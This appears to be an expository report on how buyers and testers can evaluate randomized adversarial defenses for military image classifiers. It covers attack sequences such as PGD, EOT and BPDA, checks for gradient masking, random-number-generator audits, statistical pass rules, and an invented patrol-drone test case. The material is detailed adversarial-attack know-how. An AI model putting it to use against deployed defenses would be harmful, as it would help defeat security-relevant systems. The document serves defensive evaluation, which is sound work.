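More draws shrink only the second term. Suppose a test of 100 images, with 50 draws each, gives an average accuracy of 80 percent. If the defense is right 80 percent of the time on every image, the margin of error is about one percentage point, as it would be for 5,000 independent cases. If it is always right on 80 images and always wrong on the other 20, the margin is about eight points, and more draws would not reduce it.

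Sharad and colleagues repeated their experiments 200 times and reported accuracies to a hundredth of a percentage point. But they used only 100 adversarial examples per attack, so the margin of error for a single attack can reach ten points. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images and rightly dismissed a difference of 1.17 points between two attacks, because it came from three images.

They also call it statistically invalid to judge each image by one purification. That criticism holds for claims about individual images, but one draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the average across images, provided the tester makes the draw after the attack has finished. Extra draws are worthwhile because they take far less computation than attacking another image, and the tester needs them to score repeated attempts.

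Wang and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimate of a *k*-attempt robustness score exists unless the tester has at least *k* draws per input. With fewer draws, the usual estimate tends to be too high. In their DiffPure test, 46.3 percent of images failed on some draws but not others. Judging each image by one draw overstated ten-attempt robustness by about 18 percentage points.

With enough draws, the tester can count how many groups of *k* contain no mistake. If *wᵢ* of the *m* answers for input *i* are wrong, the estimate is

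$$\hat B_k=\frac1n\sum_i\binom{m-w_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses the counterpart of this formula to estimate how often a model solves a math problem at least once in *k* tries. For an input with five wrong answers in 50 draws, the survival formula gives a 31.1 percent chance of surviving ten attempts. Raising the observed 90 percent to the tenth power gives 34.9 percent, but this method overestimates survival on average.

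### How many trials are enough

The tester also needs a lower limit on the success rate that allows for luck. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) calculates one from repeated draws on a single input, and its system abstains unless the limit for the leading class exceeds one half. When no trial fails, the calculation is simple. If the true success rate were 95 percent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be

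$$0.95^{59}=0.048$$

A lower success rate would make such a run even less likely. So 59 trials without a failure support a success rate of at least 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Higher rates need many more trials:

| Success rate to support | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, supporting 95 percent takes 93 trials instead of 59. The tester has to set the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the results look good would invalidate the calculation.

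The 59 trials support a claim about a single image if they are all draws on that image, or about average accuracy on images of a given kind if they are single draws on 59 randomly chosen images of that kind. To claim that at least 95 percent of images are each right at least 95 percent of the time, the tester must sample many images and draw repeatedly on each. Sixty-two images with 59 draws each are enough if all 3,658 answers are right. For a 95 percent chance that the model gets one image right in all ten attempts, its success rate per draw on that image must be about 99.5 percent. Showing this takes 585 draws without a mistake.

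These limits account only for sampling error, not for the possibility of a stronger attack. No number of extra draws would have corrected DiffPure's 88 percent figure.

### Matching the score to the use

For a single pass, as when a drone classifies a target once and moves on, the average *A* is the right score. Kassis and colleagues object that a few fragile inputs can dominate an average, and that an average doesn't distinguish failed draws from fragile inputs. On a single pass, though, a 10 percent risk on each of ten targets produces the same expected number of errors as certain failure on one and none on the other nine.

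For repeated passes, the right measure depends on whether the attacker or the defender needs only one success. If one mistake lets the attacker through a checkpoint, the tester should report *Bₖ* for a realistic number of attempts. If one correct detection exposes a hidden vehicle, the tester should instead report 1 − *Cₖ*, along with the false alarm rate over the same number of looks. Each look must use a new draw, though an image that fools every draw will still go undetected.

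A system that combines several draws into one answer should be scored on that answer. Kassis and colleagues recommend combining the draws by majority vote. With ten purifications per image, DiffPure kept 39.5 percent accuracy under majority vote, but 17.2 percent when any single mistake counted as a failure. Voting takes ten times the computation per answer, and an attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new vote each time.

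For a fleet of identical units, testers also need to know how much of the fleet one adversarial example can defeat. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, measure the share of adversarial examples that fool at least a fraction *q* of the installations when each has its own random seed. If 20 drones run the same deterministic model, any example that fools one fools them all. Suppose instead that the model is randomized and an example fools each drone with a probability of 30 percent, independently. It will almost certainly fool at least one drone, but it has only a 5 percent chance of fooling ten or more. If the probability for each drone is 70 percent, that chance rises to 98 percent.

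## What must an acceptance test require before randomness counts as robustness?

A buyer should credit randomness with robustness only if the system keeps its claimed accuracy under the strongest attacks the testers can build. It must also do better than the same system with its randomness fixed, and better than an ordinary adversarially trained model that uses the same amount of computing. US and UK defense rules call for tests with deceptive inputs but include no method for testing a randomized defense.

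### What official guidance asks for now

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, which check whether an AI-enabled system works in realistic conditions, and live fire tests, which assess, among other things, how well it survives attack. Live fire tests must include evasion, defined as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive the system, which covers adversarial examples. Testers are supposed to use the latest scientific methods, but the manual sets no minimum strength for the attack, so a weak one might satisfy the wording.

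The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and leaves out generative AI until test procedures mature. It covers ordinary image classifiers, but it is less clear whether it covers a classifier behind a diffusion purifier, because the purifier is a generative model.

According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. It recommends involving testers early in development, which is also the easiest time to build in the controls they will need to test a randomized defense.

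The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, *JSP 936* (2024), requires security analyses to consider misleading inputs that cause a wrong output. Project teams must report any known remaining weakness to the person responsible for the risk. A second part of the policy is not public, according to a guide produced with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory.

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives the clearest advice on attacks, though it is guidance and not a purchasing rule. NIST calls for testing with strong adaptive attacks and says developers should try to break their own defenses. It lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as three resilient kinds of defense. However, in discussing evasion, it describes EOT only as a way to make adversarial examples survive real-world changes such as a new viewing angle.

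DARPA designed GARD partly in response to simplistic robustness measures that may have little to do with security, and planned to test defenses in realistic scenarios. The program produced the Armory test bed, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (a library of attacks and defenses), a dataset for studying physical patches, and a set of practice defenses from Google Research. Armory's successor, Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*, has funding from DARPA and the US Army. Its sample exercise uses PGD to attack a classifier of food photographs.

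CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's AI office, lists Armory and the Toolbox among its test tools. They make attacks easier to run, but testers still have to choose attacks that suit the defense.

| Document | Covers deceptive inputs | Mentions adaptive attacks | Mentions randomized defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | Yes | No | No |
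| MOD, main text of JSP 936 | Yes | No | No |
| NIST, attack taxonomy | Yes | Yes | Randomized smoothing |
| DARPA, GARD program page | Yes | No | No |
| Two Six Technologies, Armory project page | Yes | No | No |

### The order of the test

The evidence on random defenses suggests the following sequence, which starts with the cheapest attacks:

1. Write down a specific claim.
2. Give the testers the code, the distribution of draws and control of the seed.
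3. Run ordinary PGD until more steps stop helping.
4. Run EOT with more and more draws until accuracy stops falling.
5. Replace approximate gradients with exact ones where they exist.
6. Attack each model separately, then in groups.
7. Try surrogate and query attacks.
8. Repeat the finished attacks as often as a real attacker could.
9. Disclose the secrets and attack again.

The testers also look for gradient masking throughout, audit the random number generator, and run two comparisons before deciding.

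### A specific claim and full access

A claim such as "our randomized model resists attack" is too vague to test. The vendor must state the task, the perturbation budget, what the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets, and the lowest accuracy the system will keep under attack. The vendor must also state a minimum clean accuracy, a rule for counting rejected images, and how much of the robustness it attributes to randomness.

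The buyer should choose the images, the number of random draws and the pass rule before testing starts, because someone who chooses them afterward can often find a combination that makes the system pass. The Department of Defense's manual already requires a separate set of test data that developers never see.

Testers then need the source code, the model's weights and the probability of each draw. The same manual tells test organizations to help shape contracts that give them access to model designs, trained weights and training methods. It does not mention draw probabilities or control of the seed, so the contract should name both. If a vendor cannot supply the code, testers may have to rebuild the defense, as Sitawarin and colleagues had to with BaRT.

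Seed control lets testers reproduce any output exactly. They can run the delivered system and their own copy on the same images and seeds, and check that the outputs match. A mismatch could come from a different processor or lower numerical precision, and would mean the attacks target the wrong system. The MOD requires project teams to analyze such differences between the test environment and the final system.

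Before judging a new defense, the testers should also show that they can reproduce a known attack on a randomized defense, such as the 2018 EOT attack that reduced the accuracy of a model defended by random resizing to zero.

### White-box attacks, from simple to strong

The testers first run ordinary PGD, with one random draw of the defense per step, because this attack alone broke several published random defenses. If it succeeds, the buyer also learns that an attacker needs little skill. The testers try several step sizes and keep doubling the number of steps. Suppose that, on 1,000 images, one doubling makes 20 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about one point. The fall could be due to chance, so the testers double the steps again before stopping.

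For EOT, the testers use 1, 4, 16 and 64 draws per step, and more if necessary. They should stop only after two increases in a row make no real difference, because progress can stall and then resume. This happened when attackers averaged repeated queries against random logit scaling.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes a standard of at least 50 draws for testing diffusion purifiers. A fixed number is easy to write into a contract, but noisier gradients need more draws, so 50 is at best a sensible minimum.

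The gradients themselves also need checking, because several early tests of purifiers used bad ones. With the seed fixed at *s*, the testers move the image *x* a small distance *h* in a random direction *u* and compare two numbers:

$$\frac{L(x+hu,s)-L(x-hu,s)}{2h}\approx\nabla_xL(x,s)\cdot u$$

The left side is the measured change in the loss, and the right side is the change that the attack program predicts. If they differ, the program has an error or the defense includes a step, such as rounding, with no usable gradient. Without a fixed seed, the two measurements on the left would use different random draws, and the noise could hide the change in loss.

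For a step with no usable gradient, the testers try Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) with several differentiable approximations of the step, because the choice of approximation made a large difference against Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). Even a correct gradient may be useless for an attack, as it was against the original energy-based purifier, so testing with BPDA cannot replace the other attacks.

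If the defense uses several models, the testers attack them one at a time and then in groups, using ARC and the lattice climber, because EOT alone can fail against such a defense.

For each image, the testers keep the most damaging example from any attack, choosing it on one set of random draws and scoring it on another. Suppose eight attacks each produce an example that the defense still classifies correctly 90 percent of the time, and the testers try each example on ten draws. There is a 44 percent chance that at least one example will seem to have cut accuracy to 70 percent or less. Scoring the chosen example on new draws removes this bias.

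### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms that should make testers distrust a good result:

| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one | The iterative attack should be able to find anything that one step can |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | The white-box attacker can run every black-box attack too |
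| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Useful gradients should make the search easier |
| A larger budget does not help the attacker | It includes every change that the smaller budget allows |
| An unlimited budget leaves the model partly accurate | The attacker could replace the whole image |

The suggested check for the third symptom is to try at least 100,000 random points within the budget. For the last symptom, testers should expect a random system's accuracy to be close to zero, not exactly zero, because the system may still guess correctly on some draws. Testers should use the same scoring rule and enough new draws throughout, or noise may look like a symptom.

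If any of these symptoms appears, the testers have to improve the attack and measure again. An attack can still be too weak when none of them appears. In the earlier example with two linear classifiers, EOT wrongly suggested full accuracy at a budget of 1. At a budget of 1.7, the same attack fools both classifiers, so accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. Both budget checks therefore look normal despite the error at a budget of 1.

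Automated tools can run some of these checks. Talluri's open-source tool, Auto-ART, has more than 50 attacks and a quick screening stage that looks for gradient masking before the computationally intensive attacks begin. The screening was correct for 92 percent of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't show how many cases of masking it missed, which matters more to a buyer.

Auto-ART also estimates robustness from how well a model separates the classes internally, which is about 30 times faster than running PGD. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so if there are no ties, the two methods put at least 90 percent of pairs of models in the same order. But AutoAttack is unreliable on random models, so agreement with it is weak evidence for a random defense. Testers can use a quick screen to decide what to attack first, but they should never pass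 a defense because it scored well on one.

### Outsiders, repeated attempts and disclosed secrets

Surrogate and query attacks measure the threat from an enemy without a copy of the system, and they also check the white-box attacks. The surrogates should include an adversarially trained model and a copy of the defense built from the same recipe, because attacks using each kind have exposed weaknesses that other attacks missed.

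According to NIST, recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so the buyer would learn little from a test limited to 100 unless the real system enforced that limit. Attackers may need more queries to average out the defense's randomness, so testers should vary both the size of each trial change to the input and the number of times they repeat it, within the total number of queries allowed.

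The tester then submits each finished adversarial example repeatedly, with a new random draw each time, as many times as the robustness claim allows. The score depends on whether the attacker or the defender needs only one success.

Finally, the testers disclose the secrets in two stages. First, the attacker gets everything a captured unit could reveal, such as weights, keys and hidden transformations. A system meant for the front line must meet its claim at this stage. Then the attacker also learns each random draw in advance. The further drop in accuracy is the most the defender would lose if the random number generator failed.

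### The random number generator

The testers audit the random number generator in the delivered equipment, because testing a clean laboratory copy cannot reveal tampering in the delivered one. They examine both the raw bits and the finished noise, using samples as large as those that exposed the altered generators in Dahiya's experiments. They also count how often the system makes each draw. If it should choose a model 20 percent of the time, they can estimate the real frequency to within about 0.8 percentage points from 10,000 queries.

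Testers should also check that the random draws differ after each restart, since a device that returns to the same seed would repeat its draws after every power cut. If a generator had only 65,536 possible seeds, about 300 restarts would give an even chance of seeing a repeat. With about four billion seeds, it would take some 77,000. A modest number of restarts can therefore catch some bad designs but not all, so testers must also inspect how the device collects its seed. They should also disconnect the source of randomness and check that the device reports the fault.

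### Two comparisons and a pass rule

A randomized defense can score well for reasons other than its randomness. To check, the testers fix the randomness, for example by always using one model or one noise pattern, and attack that version with the setting known to the attacker. They try several settings and use separate images to choose the best one. If the fixed system does as well as the random one, the robustness comes from something else, such as adversarial training.

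This comparison tends to favor randomness because a fixed system is easier to attack. Any weakness left in the attack on the random version makes the benefit of randomness look larger than it is.

The other comparison is with a deterministic, adversarially trained model that takes the same time per answer on the same hardware. If the random system averages ten draws for each answer, the deterministic model may be a network that takes ten times as long to run as a single draw. Both should have similar training data and training time. NIST advises comparing accuracy and robustness together, which prevents a vendor from reporting a gain in robustness without the large loss of clean accuracy that came with it.

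Let *A_R* be the random system's accuracy on the most damaging examples, *A_F* that of the fixed version and *A_D* that of the deterministic rival. The system passes if

$$\mathrm{low}(A_R)\ge c,\qquad \mathrm{low}(A_R-A_F)\ge g,\qquad \mathrm{low}(A_R-A_D)>0$$

Here "low" is the lower limit of the estimate at 95 percent confidence, *c* is the accuracy the vendor claims, and *g* is the claimed gain from randomness, which must be greater than zero. The system must also meet its minimum clean accuracy, pass the generator audit and show no unexplained signs of gradient masking.

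A system that meets only the first condition may still be worth buying, but the buyer should record its measured accuracy and not count its randomness as robustness.

### Models made in the field

Some moving-target defenses make new models after delivery, so the models used in the acceptance test may be replaced within a day. The buyer is in effect accepting the process that makes the models. The Department of Defense's manual covers part of this problem. It tells testers to consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

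The testers should run the process that generates the models many times, on several devices, and attack a random sample of the resulting models. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated draws, so 59 good models out of 59 support the claim that at least 95 percent of the models from that process are good. If each new model starts from the previous one, small changes can build up, so the sample should include later generations as well as early ones.

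Even if only 1 percent of models are weak, about 18 percent of devices that make 20 models a night will have at least one weak model by morning. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one weak model can do. A vote among the 20 would limit that damage.

An attacker can also run the process that generates the models, as in the DeepMTD experiments. Testers should therefore use it to generate a second set of models, build adversarial examples that fool as many of them as possible, and try those examples on models the attack has not used.

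New models from an unchanged process need only spot checks. A change to the training data, the range of transformations, the probabilities, the processor or the random number generator requires another full test. The Department of Defense's manual requires program managers to define what will trigger testing once a system is in service, and the MOD requires checks of both old and new behavior after an update. The buyer should also count a newly published attack as a trigger, which neither source does, because a new attack can lower robust accuracy even if the system hasn't changed.

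### An invented claim, tested

The company, system and numbers in this example are invented. A company offers a vehicle classifier for a patrol drone. For each image, the classifier picks one of three adversarially trained models with equal probability and crops the image at random. The company claims at least 85 percent accuracy on clean images. It also claims at least 55 percent accuracy when an enemy who has a captured drone attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and one attempt per image. It attributes at least ten percentage points of the accuracy under attack to randomness.

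The testers use 1,000 new images and score each finished example on 100 new draws. They get these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 90% |
| PGD, one draw per step, until accuracy levels off | 71% |
| EOT, until more draws make no difference | 63% |
| EOT with exact gradients through the crop | 60% |
| Each model separately, then in groups | 51% |
| Examples from surrogate models | 64% |
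| Query attack, 1,000 queries per image | 72% |
| Most damaging example from any attack | 48% |
| Same attacks with each draw disclosed | 45% |
| Best single model with a fixed crop | 46% |
| Deterministic rival with the same response time | 50% |

After the EOT attacks, accuracy is 60 percent with a margin of error of at most about three points, so the system still seems to meet its claim of 55 percent. The attacks on separate models then lower accuracy to 51 percent, and the strongest examples together lower it to 48, so the system fails the first condition.

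The random system also fails the other two requirements. Randomness adds two points over the best fixed version, far short of the claimed ten, and the deterministic rival scores two points higher than the random system. It therefore fails the test, and the buyer gives no credit for randomness.

The company might reply that the system kept 64 percent accuracy against surrogate attacks and 72 percent against query attacks, and offer a narrower claim about enemies who have no copy of the system. The buyer could consider that claim but would need new images to test it, because the company chose it after seeing the results. The buyer would also have to accept that the claim stops holding once an enemy captures a drone.

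### Objections

**The test takes too much computing time.** An attack on 1,000 images with 1,000 steps and 64 draws per step needs 64 million gradient computations. At 1,000 per second, that takes about 18 hours on one processor. If the defense is a purifier that takes 100 times as long to run, the same attack takes 74 days. Testers also have to run many attacks.

Testers can stop as soon as one attack brings accuracy clearly below the claimed level. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to break a defense, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Weak systems therefore take little testing to reject, and most of the effort goes into testing those that might deserve credit.

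If the full test would still take too long, the testers can tell the attacker each random draw, so the attack doesn't need to average over draws. The 74-day attack then takes a little over a day. If the attack is strong, it gives a cautious estimate of robustness, because an attacker who doesn't know the draws cannot do better. The buyer can use that estimate and give no further credit for randomness.

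AI agents may also reduce the labor of building attacks. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75 percent of simplified exercise defenses but only 13 percent of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 21 percent of the real ones. Newer models are more capable, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. If an agent finds a working attack, the defense is breakable, but an agent's failure to find one is no better proof of robustness than a person's.

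Testers can examine the design in a secure facility, on the vendor's premises if necessary, and keep both the code and the successful adversarial examples there to protect trade secrets and keep the defense from the enemy. The MOD accepts that full visibility is sometimes impossible, but then asks for another way to gain sufficient understanding. If the testers see only the defense's outputs, they can support only a claim about attackers who also see only the outputs.

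**Many real attackers do not compute gradients.** NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages was unsure about and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. RAND's drone trials also suggest that cruder methods often work better in the field than adversarial patches. A random defense could survive EOT and still miss a vehicle under a net, so an acceptance test should include crude changes and a physical trial with real cameras and distances.

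The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) predicts that the US Air Force will depend on cyber defenses to deny attackers access to data and queries. A buyer who trusts those defenses can accept a claim of robustness against only a weaker attacker, as long as the contract states that limit. For equipment that an enemy may capture, the white-box test is the realistic one. The attacker does not need rare skills either, since anyone can download Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for free.
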